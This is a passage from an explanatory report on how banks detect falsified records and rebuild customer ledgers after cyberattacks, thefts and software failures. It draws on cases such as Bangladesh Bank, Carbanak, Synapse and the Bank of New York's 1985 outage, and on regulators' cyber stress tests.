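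Payments that customers had scheduled through Hilltop Bank did not go out, but payments that lenders collect from customers' accounts were supposed to continue, according to K2 Radio's *Hilltop Bank Shutting Down Systems To Stop The Threat* (2026). The bank promised to reimburse late fees. It reopened five offices for limited transactions on 10 September, according to McFarland's *Hilltop Bank Shutdown Just Confirms Why Wyoming Needs Gold, Lawmaker Says* (2026).

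Hilltop therefore had new transactions to enter for every day its systems were down, and the evidence for them was in different places:

- The card network and processor had the purchases and withdrawals.
- The clearing house had the payments that lenders collected.
- Any recent copy of the accounts should contain the instructions for scheduled payments that never went out.
- The reopened offices presumably had paper slips for whatever customers did there.

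The third group needs particular care. Suppose a customer's car payment was due on 10 September, and she paid the lender by debit card when she heard that the transfer would not go out. If Hilltop runs the missed payments once its systems are working again, she pays twice. The bank can avoid this by cancelling the missed payments or asking customers first, but cancelling leaves some bills unpaid and asking is slow.

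A week after the first disruption, seven of Hilltop's eight offices were open, but cards still had the daily cap, the website was down and the bank had given no date for full restoration, according to *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident* (Pape, 2026). The bank's spokesman had at first suggested that recovery might take several days, perhaps through the weekend.

Hilltop has not disclosed how it would restore its accounts or whether it had a Sheltered Harbor vault. It probably did not activate one that week, because a restoration platform lets customers see their balances as well as withdraw cash, and Hilltop's customers could only use their cards or visit an office.

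### Wiped machines in South Korea, Chile and Iran

Ransomware gangs want to be paid, so they usually leave victims a way to get their files back. Some attackers simply destroy them.

On 12 April 2011, commands from a contractor's laptop deleted files on 273 of the 587 servers at Nonghyup, a South Korean farm cooperative with a large banking business. The damage reportedly reached servers that the bank kept for disaster recovery. Cash machines and branches were working again within days, but some card services took more than two weeks. Nonghyup also lost records of some card transactions. It could look for them in the records that merchants and card processors keep, but it reportedly could not recover everything. South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea, though some security specialists doubted the evidence.

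Nonghyup was hit again on 20 March 2013, when malicious software wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. Shinhan, another of the banks, restored its main services within hours. Much of the damage was to desktop computers and cash machines, whose software a bank can reinstall without knowing anyone's balance, so the number of wiped machines is a poor guide to how hard it is to rebuild the accounts.

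An attack on Banco de Chile in May 2018 provided cover for a theft by disabling about 9,000 workstations and 500 servers. While staff were dealing with the attack, thieves sent forged payment instructions through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. They took about $10 million, much of which went to Hong Kong. The bank said the money was its own and customers' accounts were unaffected.

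SWIFT and the receiving banks had records of the forged payments, so wiping the bank's computers could not hide them for long. The bank's ledger had to show both the payments and a claim for the stolen money, as with the forged payment of 200 at the toy bank.

The most extreme claim of destruction concerns Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank that handles payments for the country's armed forces. On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow announced that it had destroyed the bank's data. Customers reported closed branches and trouble using their accounts. Iranian media acknowledged disruption and predicted a quick recovery. The claim is one of the hardest to check because the attackers had reason to exaggerate, the government had reason to play down the damage, and neither published enough for an outsider to tell whether the bank's ledger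 survived.

### What the victims recovered from

| Victim | Time without normal service | Records that probably helped | What stayed missing or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonghyup, 2011 | Days for cash, over two weeks for some card services | Surviving servers, outside card records | Some card transactions |
| Banco de Chile, 2018 | Days at branches | SWIFT's and receiving banks' records | About $10 million |
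| ION, 2023 | About a week | Exchanges' and clearing houses' records, ION's restored data | Five market totals, which the CFTC estimated |
| ICBC's US arm, 2023 | Not disclosed | BNY Mellon's ledger, trading partners' records | How it rebuilt its books |
| Patelco, 2024 | Sixteen days for most services | Not disclosed | Which copy it restored |
| Hilltop, 2026 | More than a week | Card networks' and clearing houses' records | Cause, any data loss, which copy it restored |

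Of the ways to rebuild accounts, outside records have the strongest support in these cases. In the ION and ICBC incidents, firms kept trading, slowly and at some cost, because other institutions had records of their trades. But those firms dealt mostly with other institutions, and every Treasury or futures trade involves at least one other party with its own books. Retail banks also have to rebuild internal transfers, which no other institution records. Patelco and Hilltop disclosed nothing about theirs.

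No public report attributes a bank's recovery to an isolated vault. This is weak evidence against vaults, because the reports generally don't identify which copy a victim restored, and a bank may have used a good offline backup without saying so. The Nonghyup case is better evidence that it is dangerous to let the same administrator accounts reach both live and backup machines.

ION is the one case where a service provider's copy clearly mattered. It restored a single service, and its clients then returned in turn. But all 42 clients had to wait for the same supplier, and good backups of their own could not speed up its work. A single supplier can also have far more clients than that. TruStage, which supplies insurance and other services to credit unions, says that it serves 93% of them. By August 2026 it was facing 14 lawsuits over an outage lasting months (Pape, 2026, *CU vendor TruStage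 faces 14 suits over monthslong outage*), and on 12 August its status page still read "Investigating". It is not clear that the outage damaged any member's account, so it is evidence about dependence on suppliers rather than about lost ledgers.

After Hilltop, CyberWyoming, a non-profit that advises small businesses, decided to keep a month's payroll at a second bank. Its head advises businesses that spread their money to choose banks that do not share the same software. This safeguard is inexpensive, though a business may have trouble finding out which core provider a bank uses.

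Keeping the live ledger separate from a bank's other systems may be more valuable than any copy of it. Highland Bank in Minnesota lost its email, phones and website over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, but said its core banking system, tellers and cash machines continued to operate normally. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Three-week outage of some electronic systems at Highland Bank continues to disrupt* (2024) reported that the disruption lasted nearly three weeks and that the bank's chief executive put the cost at "thousands of dollars". He declined to give the cause, so it may not have been an attack, but the case shows that a bank can operate for weeks without email if its account records are intact.

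Ransom payments complicate all of these comparisons. LockBit claimed that it had received payment in both the ION and ICBC cases, and neither company confirmed it. A victim that pays may get a key that decrypts its files. Recovery with such a key is weak evidence of how good the victim's backups were. The victim would also need to reconcile the decrypted data as carefully as an old copy, because the attackers had controlled it.

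### Recoveries that nobody hears about

Successful recoveries rarely make the news. Uinta Bank, a small US bank, noticed suspicious activity on 19 December 2025, brought in specialists and restored all its operations with minimal disruption. The incident became public through a notice telling the Nebraska authorities that the intruder had copied some files, which state laws on stolen personal data require. If the intruder had only encrypted the bank's records, and the bank had restored them overnight, there might have been no notice.

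Suppose attackers encrypt records at 100 banks, and 90 restore a clean copy within a day while the other ten are down for weeks. If the press hears about all ten long outages but only one in twenty of the short ones, no more than a third of the 14 or 15 banks it reports on will have recovered quickly. Anyone relying on news reports would conclude that backups usually fail, although they worked at 90 of the 100 banks.

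Regulators know more about these incidents than the public does. Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their regulator of serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and Hilltop reported its incident to the OCC and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Regulators do not normally publish these notices, and the rule requires only a prompt warning. It does not require banks to explain how they later rebuilt their ledgers.

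Victims also have good reasons to say little. Lawsuits follow quickly, and Patelco faced two class actions by the time its services returned. Details about backups could help the next attacker. Early statements may turn out to be wrong, as one Hilltop customer pointed out when defending the bank's silence. Public reports therefore describe outages in hours and dollars and almost never give the figures that matter most for rebuilding accounts, such as the age of the backup copy, the number of transactions replayed and the number of customers whose balances changed afterwards.

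A bank can also be wrong about how well it recovered its records. If Patelco or Nonghyup restored a few internal transfers incorrectly and the customers never complained, the bank would have counted those accounts as correctly restored.

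## Cases in which records were false and nobody noticed at first

The best-documented case of falsified payment records is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. On the night of Thursday 4 February, thieves sent 35 orders to move a total of $951 million out of the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared into casinos.

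The thieves also hid the transfers. The Star's *Software, printer problems delayed discovery of Bangladesh heist* (2016) reported, from the bank's complaint to police, that someone had manipulated the computer used for SWIFT transfers so staff could not see the outgoing requests or their receipts. On Friday morning Zubair Bin Huda, a joint director, found that the printer had not produced the usual overnight confirmations, and he could not print them manually. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he said in the complaint, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, and NDTV reported that other employees decided to leave the repair until the next day.

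Bloomberg's *Empty Printer Tray Among Missed Cues Cited in Bangladesh Hack* reported that the printer at Bangladesh Bank failed so often that staff did not check the SWIFT terminal. The terminal would have shown no transactions for that night, because the thieves had deleted the logs. Staff found a stack of confirmations on most mornings, so an empty list should have worried anyone who saw it.

Meanwhile, queries about the payments arrived from abroad. According to South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million*, they went unanswered because of the same fault, and the bank took nearly four days to ask other banks to stop the money. Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery* reported that officials called a number on the New York Fed's website but reached no one, and sent four emails and a fax. They sent proper stop messages two days later, when the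 SWIFT system was working again. The New York Fed replied on 9 February.

The authoritative record, the New York Fed's ledger, was correct the whole time and showed the money leaving. The thieves falsified only the records in Dhaka, which they needed to keep false for one long weekend. (Dhaka was closed on Friday and Saturday, New York on Saturday and Sunday, and Manila had a holiday on Monday.) Because New York's ledger was correct, Bangladesh Bank could easily rebuild its accounts by entering the payments from New York's statement and recording a claim for the stolen money, as the toy bank did with the forged 200.

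### Carbanak and the inflated balances

The Carbanak gang altered banks' customer ledgers. According to *The Great Bank Robbery*, by Kaspersky, the Russian security company that investigated the thefts, the inquiry began when a Ukrainian bank asked for help because money was vanishing from its cash machines. Inflating account balances was one of the gang's several methods of theft, according to Europol's *Carbanak / Cobalt*. In an example from Visa's *Alert CARBANAK*, the thieves raised an account's balance from $1,000 to $10,000 and transferred out $9,000, so the customer still saw $1,000.

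In the same trick with the toy bank's opening figures, someone overwrites Ana's balance of 500 with 900 and then sends 400 to another bank.

| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Customer accounts add up to | Deposits in general ledger | At central bank | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Ana's balance overwritten | 900 | 300 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
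| 400 sent to another bank | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 100 |

Ana has no reason to complain about her balance, and she won't notice the theft as long as she looks only at that. The bank should find the one-sided change when it runs its check at the close, or during reconciliation if the thieves alter the general ledger too. That leaves the bank unaware for perhaps a day, which is long enough for the thieves to get the money out.

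Visa's alert cites Kaspersky's estimate that each bank lost between $2.5 million and $10 million and total losses might reach $1 billion. The gang watched a bank for two to four months before taking anything, according to eWeek's *Cyber-Criminals Steal $100s of Millions in Global Strike on Banks*. So months of a victim's backups could contain the gang's software, but only one or two nights' backups could contain false balances. A plain list of accounts, like the one in a Sheltered Harbor vault, would therefore be more useful than a full backup.

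Another gang waited much longer to cash out. Kaspersky describes a break-in that went undiscovered for about 18 months, until the intruders returned to cash out and the bank noticed in time to cancel the transactions. It is hard to say what would have prompted the bank to look if they had not come back.

### Cash withdrawals with no matching entry

When Cy uses another bank's cash machine, that bank asks the toy bank to approve the withdrawal. The toy bank approves it and takes the money off Cy's balance, and the card network later collects what the toy bank owes. In several thefts, withdrawals were approved without a matching deduction from a customer's balance.

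In the summer of 2015, a Russian bank found that it had lost millions of roubles in one night. A gang known as Metel had withdrawn the cash from other banks' machines, according to Security Affairs, while the victim's systems reversed each withdrawal, so the card balances never fell. The other banks' records exposed the theft, because their machines had paid out the cash and they wanted it back.

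In October 2018 the US government warned of a North Korean campaign that made banks' payment systems falsely approve cash withdrawals. Accomplices withdrew cash simultaneously in more than 30 countries in one 2017 incident, and in 23 countries in another in 2018. The withdrawal requests never reached the core banking system, so its records had missing entries but no false ones. The same thing seems to have happened at Cosmos Bank in India in August 2018, when thieves used cloned cards to make thousands of withdrawals in 28 countries over a weekend. Through these withdrawals and forged SWIFT payments two days later, they took about 940 million rupees ($13.5 million). The bank said that its customers' accounts were untouched. That was probably true, but it meant the records were wrong, because the withdrawals should have reduced somebody's balance.

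Two thefts, in December 2012 and February 2013, used prepaid cards after intruders had raised the cards' balances and withdrawal limits at the companies that processed them. US prosecutors said the second theft took $40 million from Bank Muscat, in Oman, through 36,000 withdrawals in about ten hours.

In all these cases, a bank that reconciles daily should find the loss when the card network's file arrives. If someone withdraws 100 abroad with Cy's card and the toy bank posts nothing, its books still show deposits of 1,000 and assets of 1,000. When the network collects its 100, the balance on the central bank's statement drops to 800, and staff have to explain why it doesn't match the bank's own records.

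### Brazil, 2025

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including the instant payment system Pix. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's connection to send payment orders that appeared to come from its clients. The money came out of those clients' accounts at the central bank. One client, BMP, lost about 541 million reais (roughly $100 million). Police arrested a C&M employee who they said had sold his login details.

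According to Brazilian press reports, BMP found out when someone at another institution telephoned at about four in the morning to ask about a strange transfer of 18 million reais. Detection took hours, compared with nearly four days in Dhaka, but instant payments had already let the thieves move the money on. The central bank's ledger and customers' balances were accurate throughout. The false records were the payment orders, so a perfect backup of BMP's accounts would not have reduced the loss. Two months later, thieves sent about 710 million reais in unauthorised payments through Sinqia, a similar company whose clients included HSBC's Brazilian arm, although the authorities blocked much of the money.

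### The Bank of New York's 32,000 transactions

Accidents are better evidence than thefts about how a bank rebuilds damaged records, since the victims and regulators have less to hide. In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most Treasury securities trades for the big Wall Street brokers. It received securities from sellers over the Fed's electronic system and passed them on to buyers. A failure between receiving and delivering a security was expensive because the Fed automatically took the price out of the bank's account when the security arrived, and the bank got the money back only when it delivered the security to the buyer (Ennis and Price 2015, *Discount Window Lending*).

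On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record number of transfers. Its newly installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, and the failure damaged the database of accounts and transactions. (A common way of storing numbers at the time could not count past 32,767, which may explain the figure.)

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, early morning | The bank tells the New York Fed that it is still finishing Wednesday's work |
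| 11:30 a.m. | The Fed learns that there is a software problem, but not how serious it is |
| 2:15 p.m. | The bank is overdrawn by more than $20 billion and expects to recover by 6 or 7 p.m. |
| 8:30 p.m. | The overdraft is nearly $30 billion, and a trickle of deliveries has begun |
| Friday, 2:15 a.m. | The Fed closes its payment system, hours late, and lends the bank $22.6 billion |
| Friday, 11 a.m. | The bank is overdrawn by another $2 billion, and the Fed stops accepting securities for it for about an hour and a half |
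| Later on Friday | The bank fixes its systems and repays the loan |

The loan was one and a half times the bank's total assets. The Los Angeles Times article *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’* put the interest for one night at $5 million.

The Fed had a complete record of every security that had arrived and what it cost. It did not know where each one had to go next, because those instructions were in the damaged database. ICBC's New York arm faced the same gap in 2023, when outside records covered what had settled but not what the parties still intended to do. The bank with the damaged database also miscalculated its own position when the system closed and overdrew its account by a further $1 billion, although its staff had been working on the problem since at least that morning.

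Fed chairman Paul Volcker defended the loan in testimony to Congress, arguing that if the Fed had refused to pay for incoming securities, other firms would have run short of cash and the trouble would have spread (Volcker 1985). The Fed's risk was small because it held the undelivered securities as collateral. But it could trust that collateral only because its own records of the securities were sound. A bank whose customer ledger is in doubt could still borrow against its bonds, but nobody could tell from its books how much it owed its depositors or whether it was solvent.

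Ennis and Price are less comfortable with the rescue. If banks expect the Fed to lend whenever their computers fail, they have less reason to pay for backup sites and testing. The Bank of New York paid 7.5%, below the market rate for overnight money that day. Volcker thought a special penalty rate might be appropriate in such cases.

Its successor, BNY Mellon, had a different accident in August 2015. The system it used to calculate the daily value of investment funds became corrupted after a software upgrade and produced wrong prices. WatersTechnology's *BNY Mellon Coping After NAV Software Glitch Affects Dozens of Funds* reported that the problem affected 60 clients and about 1,200 fund structures, and that the supplier's backup system was "concurrently corrupted". No attacker was involved, yet the backup failed along with the system it was meant to replace.

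### Synapse

The Bank of New York needed about a day to repair its records, but customers of Synapse Financial Technologies have waited more than two years for theirs to be fully repaired. Synapse was a California company that connected apps such as Yotta and Juno to banks. Customers saw their balances in the app, and the banks held the money, often in pooled accounts. Synapse kept the list of how much each customer owned and where the money was held.

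The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, described the failure in its lawsuit against Synapse, *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025). By September 2023 at the latest, Synapse and its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have, and each blamed the other. The following month, Synapse began moving many customers' money to other banks. Evolve still handled those customers' cards and incoming payments, while another bank, Lineage, sent their outgoing payments. A customer's wages might then arrive at Evolve, sit at AMG National Trust and leave through Lineage, and Synapse was responsible for tracking the money through all three.

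Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A buyer was willing to take over the business only if Synapse and Evolve first settled the shortage, and they could not. On 11 May Evolve lost access to Synapse's online dashboard of balances and stopped processing payments, as did Lineage. Customers could not use their cards, pay rent or receive wages. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) puts the number who lost access to their accounts in the tens of thousands, but press reports often gave a figure above 100,000.

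Evolve then hired consultants, and Lineage hired a former Synapse employee. Both banks compared their own records with the Federal Reserve's and with material from the court-appointed trustee, roughly as a bank would after an integrity attack. The Fed's records could confirm that money had moved between banks, but not which customers owned it. AMG began paying people in May 2024, and Evolve and Lineage in June. Some customers waited more than eight months.

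Many customers did not get everything back. Ben Goodman, an accountant interviewed by Banking Dive, had saved about $155,000 for a house, but Evolve calculated in its reconciliation that it owed him $41,000. Evolve had at one point suggested that its work would also establish what the other banks held, but its lawyer later contradicted this in court. So each bank worked out what it owed, and a customer's total depended on where Synapse had put the money.

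Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy save through an app, and the middleman's list shows their money split between two banks. Bank A has all the money it should, but Bank B is 150 short.

| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, according to the middleman | 300 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Bank B, according to the middleman | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| What customers think they have | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
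| Paid if each bank shares out what it holds | 450 | 250 | 150 | 850 |
| Paid if everyone bears the same percentage loss | 425 | 255 | 170 | 850 |

If each bank divides the money it holds among its customers, Cy loses a quarter of his savings and Ana a tenth. Neither chose a bank, because the middleman moved the money. Spreading the loss evenly seems fairer, but Bank A would have good reason to refuse, because it would have to hand over money that its records list as belonging to its own customers. Deposit insurance did not help either, since the FDIC pays when a bank fails and none of these banks had failed.

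The size of the shortfall is still uncertain. The CFPB gives the trustee's estimate as $60 million to $90 million, while Fintech Business Weekly reports that the trustee repeatedly said $65 million to $95 million. Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse* reports that customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held $219 million, a difference of $46 million.

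Fines on unrelated companies are supposed to cover the missing part. According to CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, the court's judgment of 12 September 2025 included a penalty of $1. A bankrupt company couldn't have paid much more, and even $1 lets the CFPB use a fund that pools penalties from all its cases. On 28 November 2025 it set aside $46,248,291 for Synapse's customers, according to CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*.

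That sum matches the $46 million difference, so it might cover the whole loss, but if the trustee's range is right, it covers between about half and three-quarters of the shortfall. The head of AMG said in American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* that she hoped it was a full reimbursement. The allocation also uses nearly all the money the fund had. CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows $47.3 million available at the end of September 2025, and the rules limit each allocation to what was available on that date.

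By May 2026 the CFPB was not yet taking claims. That month California fined Yotta $1 million and ordered it to tell customers in the state how they might get relief, according to Banking Dive. Customers with money in their accounts on 17 May 2024 may be eligible. Fintech Business Weekly calculated that in past cases the first payment came an average of 682 days after the judgment. At that pace, the first payment in this case would come in late July 2027, more than three years after the freeze. On 31 July 2026 PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) reported that Lineage had settled with its regulator.

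No one has shown that an attacker tampered with Synapse's ledger, but the banks would have faced much the same work if one had secretly corrupted it. That work took months, even with the Fed's records, a trustee and cooperative customers. The banks also started late. The discrepancy had shown up in reconciliation, and Synapse and Evolve had known about it for about eight months before the freeze, but nobody had resolved it.

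### Why nearly all the known tampering was theft

The records that exposed the thefts were mostly created by the thefts themselves:

| Case | What was false | Time until someone raised the alarm | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | The bank's own list of payments | One to four days | Queries from abroad, the New York Fed's ledger |
| Carbanak, from about 2013 | Customers' balances | Rarely published | Missing cash |
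| Metel, 2015 | Reversed withdrawals | One night | Other banks' cash machines |
| C&M Software, 2025 | Payment orders | Hours | A call from another institution, the central bank's ledger |

To steal from a bank, thieves have to move money somewhere they can spend it, which leaves an entry in somebody else's books or an empty cash machine. They can delay discovery but not prevent it, and they have little reason to keep the records false once they have the money. The false records in these cases therefore lasted only days, even where the intruders had been present for months.

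Someone who only wants to corrupt the records has no such deadline. A false internal transfer could stay in the ledger until a customer objects. By then, all of the toy bank's daily copies might contain it.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that false records can go unnoticed for a long time when no money has to move. Wirecard's accounts included €1.9 billion that it said was in trustee accounts at two Philippine banks, but the money did not exist. The fraud had gone on for years when, in June 2020, both banks said that the documents confirming the balances were forged. Wirecard's managers were deceiving outsiders rather than attacking a bank's ledger. But the false balances were accepted until someone got an answer directly from the banks, which any auditor could have asked for much earlier.

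Widespread corruption of balances is likely to surface quickly. If each customer with a false balance has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of noticing and complaining, 10,000 such customers would make about ten complaints a day, and the bank should soon suspect a common cause. With ten such customers, the first complaint would take about 100 days on average, and staff would probably treat it as one person's mistake, but the bank could repair so few balances by hand once it found them. The worst case is in between, when there are enough false balances to damage confidence in all the others but too few complaints for anyone to see the pattern.

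### Cases nobody has found

The known cases are a poor sample because they leave out those that nobody discovered. Suppose attackers altered records at 40 banks, 20 to steal and 20 to do damage, and the banks discovered 19 of the thefts but only two of the others. About 90% of the known cases would then be thefts, although thefts were half of all the cases.

The known detection delays are similarly biased towards short ones. Suppose that at the start of every year from 2017 to 2026, someone planted two sets of false records, one that took a month to find and one that took six years. By the end of 2026, investigators would have found all ten of the quick cases but only the four slow ones planted by 2020. They would report that most silent corruption comes to light within a month, because they would not know about the other six cases.

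None of this is evidence that hidden cases exist. Far fewer attackers have a motive for silent sabotage than for theft, and an attacker who wants to frighten a bank's customers has to let them find out eventually. There may be very few hidden cases, or none. But they would go unreported whether they were common or rare, so the absence of reports can't be used to estimate how common they are.

A bank can get better evidence by checking accounts at random instead of waiting for complaints. Auditors already do this on a small scale when they write to customers to confirm their balances. If 3,000 customers chosen at random all reply, and all of them agree with the bank, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one account in 1,000 is wrong. This assumes that people check their own records and that those whose balances are too high admit it. Even then, the method would find widespread corruption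 but would probably miss a small number of false balances. If ten accounts in a million were false, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them.

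## What stress tests, exercises and surveys show about recovery

Supervisors can study recovery by making banks rehearse their response to an attack. In the main European tests since 2022, the authorities told participants that an attacker had already damaged their records and asked what they would do next. The results are useful for understanding how banks would restore data and reopen, but they show almost nothing about how soon a bank would notice a false entry.

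### Restoring damaged databases

In January 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, gave 109 of them the same scenario, in which all their defences had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. Each bank had to work out which services would stop, tell customers, suppliers and the police, and find workarounds to keep operating (ECB, 2024). It then had to restore its data from backups, coordinate with outside providers and get the damaged systems running again.

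All the banks answered a 395-item questionnaire. For most of them, supervisors relied on these self-reported answers, but they visited 28 banks and required each to restore critical systems from backups in a live test (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, *Disciplining digital risk*, 2026).

The live tests are the best evidence the exercise produced, but the ECB's summary doesn't give how many succeeded, how old the restored data was or how long the work took. The ECB set no pass mark and published no results for individual banks. It concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Claims Journal (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that several lenders had shown material weaknesses in their response.

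Recovery times seem to have been one of the problems. In *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* (2024), Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that banks must be able to meet their own recovery objectives and handle worst cases. KPMG's *Latest developments in cyber security* (2024) reports that some banks cannot recover as quickly as their own plans require. KPMG sells advice on closing such gaps and doesn't say how many banks fall short, but its account fits the ECB's. A bank might decide that customers can manage without payments for four hours, then find that copying its database back takes ten.

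Even a successful live test shows only what a bank can do when it has had time to prepare. The ECB notified the 28 chosen banks in November 2023 and held its inspections the following March and April, which gave them about four months to look for unreadable backups and missing passwords. The ECB's published list of tasks includes restoring the data but not checking the restored balances against outside records, so the toy bank could complete every task and still have Ana's balance wrong.

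The test pushed banks to spend more on cybersecurity. Abidi and colleagues, some of whom work at the ECB, had access to its confidential data and found that this spending rose by about 45% on average after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. They also estimated how much each bank would be expected to spend, given its size, risks and other characteristics. Among the half of banks that fell furthest short of that estimate in 2020 and 2021, spending rose by about 81% relative to the other banks.

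Some of that rise may have happened anyway, since a bank picked out for low spending in two particular years will often spend more later. The researchers' best evidence against this is that the rise was concentrated among the low-spending banks that supervisors questioned most closely, although those banks probably also had the most to fix. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, a shorter account by Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, adds that the number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by about 41% across the sector. That should make recovery easier, because a bank may struggle to find replacement parts or staff for a system its maker no longer supports. But neither paper measures whether any bank can now restore its accounts faster.

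### False payment details in the UK

The Bank of England's 2022 test came closer to silent corruption. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, by two of the Bank's directors (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023), describes an attacker who works with a corrupt insider to change payees' details at two firms at once, so that retail payments go to the wrong accounts. The firms discover it outside business hours. Participation was voluntary and there was no pass or fail. It was a desktop exercise, so firms described their response without having to restore anything.

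An attack of this kind on the toy bank might target Ana's standing order, which pays 80 a month to her landlord's account at another bank. Someone replaces the landlord's account number in the order with a different one. The toy bank takes 80 from Ana, the central bank moves 80 between the banks, and the receiving bank credits 80 to the number it was given. All three records agree, so reconciling them finds no mismatch.

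The toy bank needs the old account number to repair the standing order. It could look in an earlier copy of its list of payees, or ask the clearing house for last month's file, which shows where the rent used to go. Breeden and Mackinnon call such records "clean data" and expect clearing houses and payment systems to be important sources of them. They want those operators to prepare to supply the data and banks to practise receiving it. They also want firms to write and test automatic reconciliation tools before an incident, which suggests that at least some participants did not have such tools ready.

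Breeden and Mackinnon also recommend helping customers while the records are in doubt, for instance with emergency cash or by extending overdrafts. If the bank lends Ana 80 to pay her landlord again, she keeps her home while staff trace the first payment. The bank then has another entry to reconcile and may lose the 80 if it recovers nothing.

The 2024 test moved to the wholesale side, where banks and investors settle large transactions with one another. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that participants worked through a suspected attack on settlement data, a confirmed attack and a longer one. Some chose to process nothing until the disruption ended because they feared that workaround payments would complicate reconciliation and delay the return to normal. Others thought that a rule on treating customers fairly prevented them from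 putting some customers' payments first.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which wrote that rule, disagreed. It replied that firms should consider prioritising the payments that matter most to market stability, and that sticking rigidly to the order in which customers submitted payments was more likely to break the rule.

Reconciliation is a more serious concern. After the ION attack, trades that brokers had entered by hand could appear twice when the supplier replayed its records. A bank that handles 50 urgent payments by hand can face the same problem, but it can list them on one sheet and check each against the replay. The concern is much stronger for a bank that plans to process 50,000 by hand.

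Participants also acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than they, or the Bank of England, could tolerate. They had mature plans for their own recovery, but most did not have a mature understanding of the Bank's limit on disruption to payments.

### Weeks of altered trades in Denmark

A 2025 test in Denmark best matches the problem of contaminated backups. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) describes an exercise that the central bank ran with the country's financial supervisor and 11 firms, including large banks, the data centres that smaller banks share, and the securities depository. In the scenario, an attacker gradually altered securities trading data for weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups might also have contained false data. According to GRC Report's *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New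 Financial Sector Resilience Measures*, participants could no longer be sure who owned which securities, and trading and settlement stopped until they completed a joint recovery.

The organisers prepared sets of corrupted data for the firms to use. No firm could work out the true position alone, so they had to pool their records and agree on how to compare and validate them. The toy bank used the same method for its lost day, but here it involved 11 organisations with different systems and different ideas of when they were ready to reopen. The firms also found it demanding to staff their own crisis teams and the sector's joint one at the same time.

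Danmarks Nationalbank doesn't report whether the firms arrived at the correct holdings or how long it would have taken them in reality. Its findings are about cooperation, and the participants are now writing a joint playbook for a breakdown in the securities market. They had none before the test, even though they depend on one another every day.

Securities records are also easier to rebuild than deposit records, because each trade has at least two parties and the depository keeps its own register. If someone had altered Ana's and Cy's balances at the toy bank for weeks through false internal transfers, the bank would have had no other firms' records to draw on. None of the published tests covers this kind of attack.

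The next results are due from Britain in summer 2027. The Bank of England's page on its renamed series, *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, describes a test launched in April 2026 on the loss of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The scenario is closer to what ION's clients went through than to a corrupted ledger.

### Industry exercises

Financial firms also run their own exercises. The best known is Quantum Dawn, which SIFMA has organised every few years since 2011. People from banks, exchanges and government agencies receive news of a simulated attack in stages and practise sharing information and making decisions. The 2021 edition simulated a ransomware attack and involved more than 240 institutions in over 20 countries. The 2023 edition simulated the loss of an important outside supplier.

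A one-day exercise like this can reveal that a bank's emergency contact list is out of date, or that two executives each think the other decides when to disconnect. Danmarks Nationalbank compares this format with its own longer test and notes that the short one creates realistic stress cheaply but leaves little time to examine decisions. In a longer test, firms can try an approach, see how it affects other firms and try again.

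Neither format proves that a bank can restore its accounts, because nobody has to load a backup. A participant who says the ledger will be back in four hours is only making a prediction. The ECB's 28 live tests are therefore more convincing, despite their limits.

Exercises have led to practical changes, including the creation of Sheltered Harbor. Such exercises seem better at exposing a missing plan than at showing that an existing one works.

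### How long intruders go unnoticed, and how often they reach the backups

The tests assume the attack has already been discovered, so evidence on detection has to come from elsewhere. One source is *M-Trends*, an annual report from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. In its 2024 investigations, across all industries, the median time from the first sign of an intruder to discovery was 11 days. The median was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 26 when an outsider such as the police told them, and 5 when the attacker told them, usually with a ransom note. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard from the attacker or another outsider.

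Although the median stay was 11 days, some intruders remain for longer than the 30 days that the toy bank keeps its copies. Kaspersky found one gang after about 18 months. Mandiant also sees only victims who discovered a break-in and could afford its help, so its sample, like any other collection of known cases, is biased towards break-ins that were found quickly.

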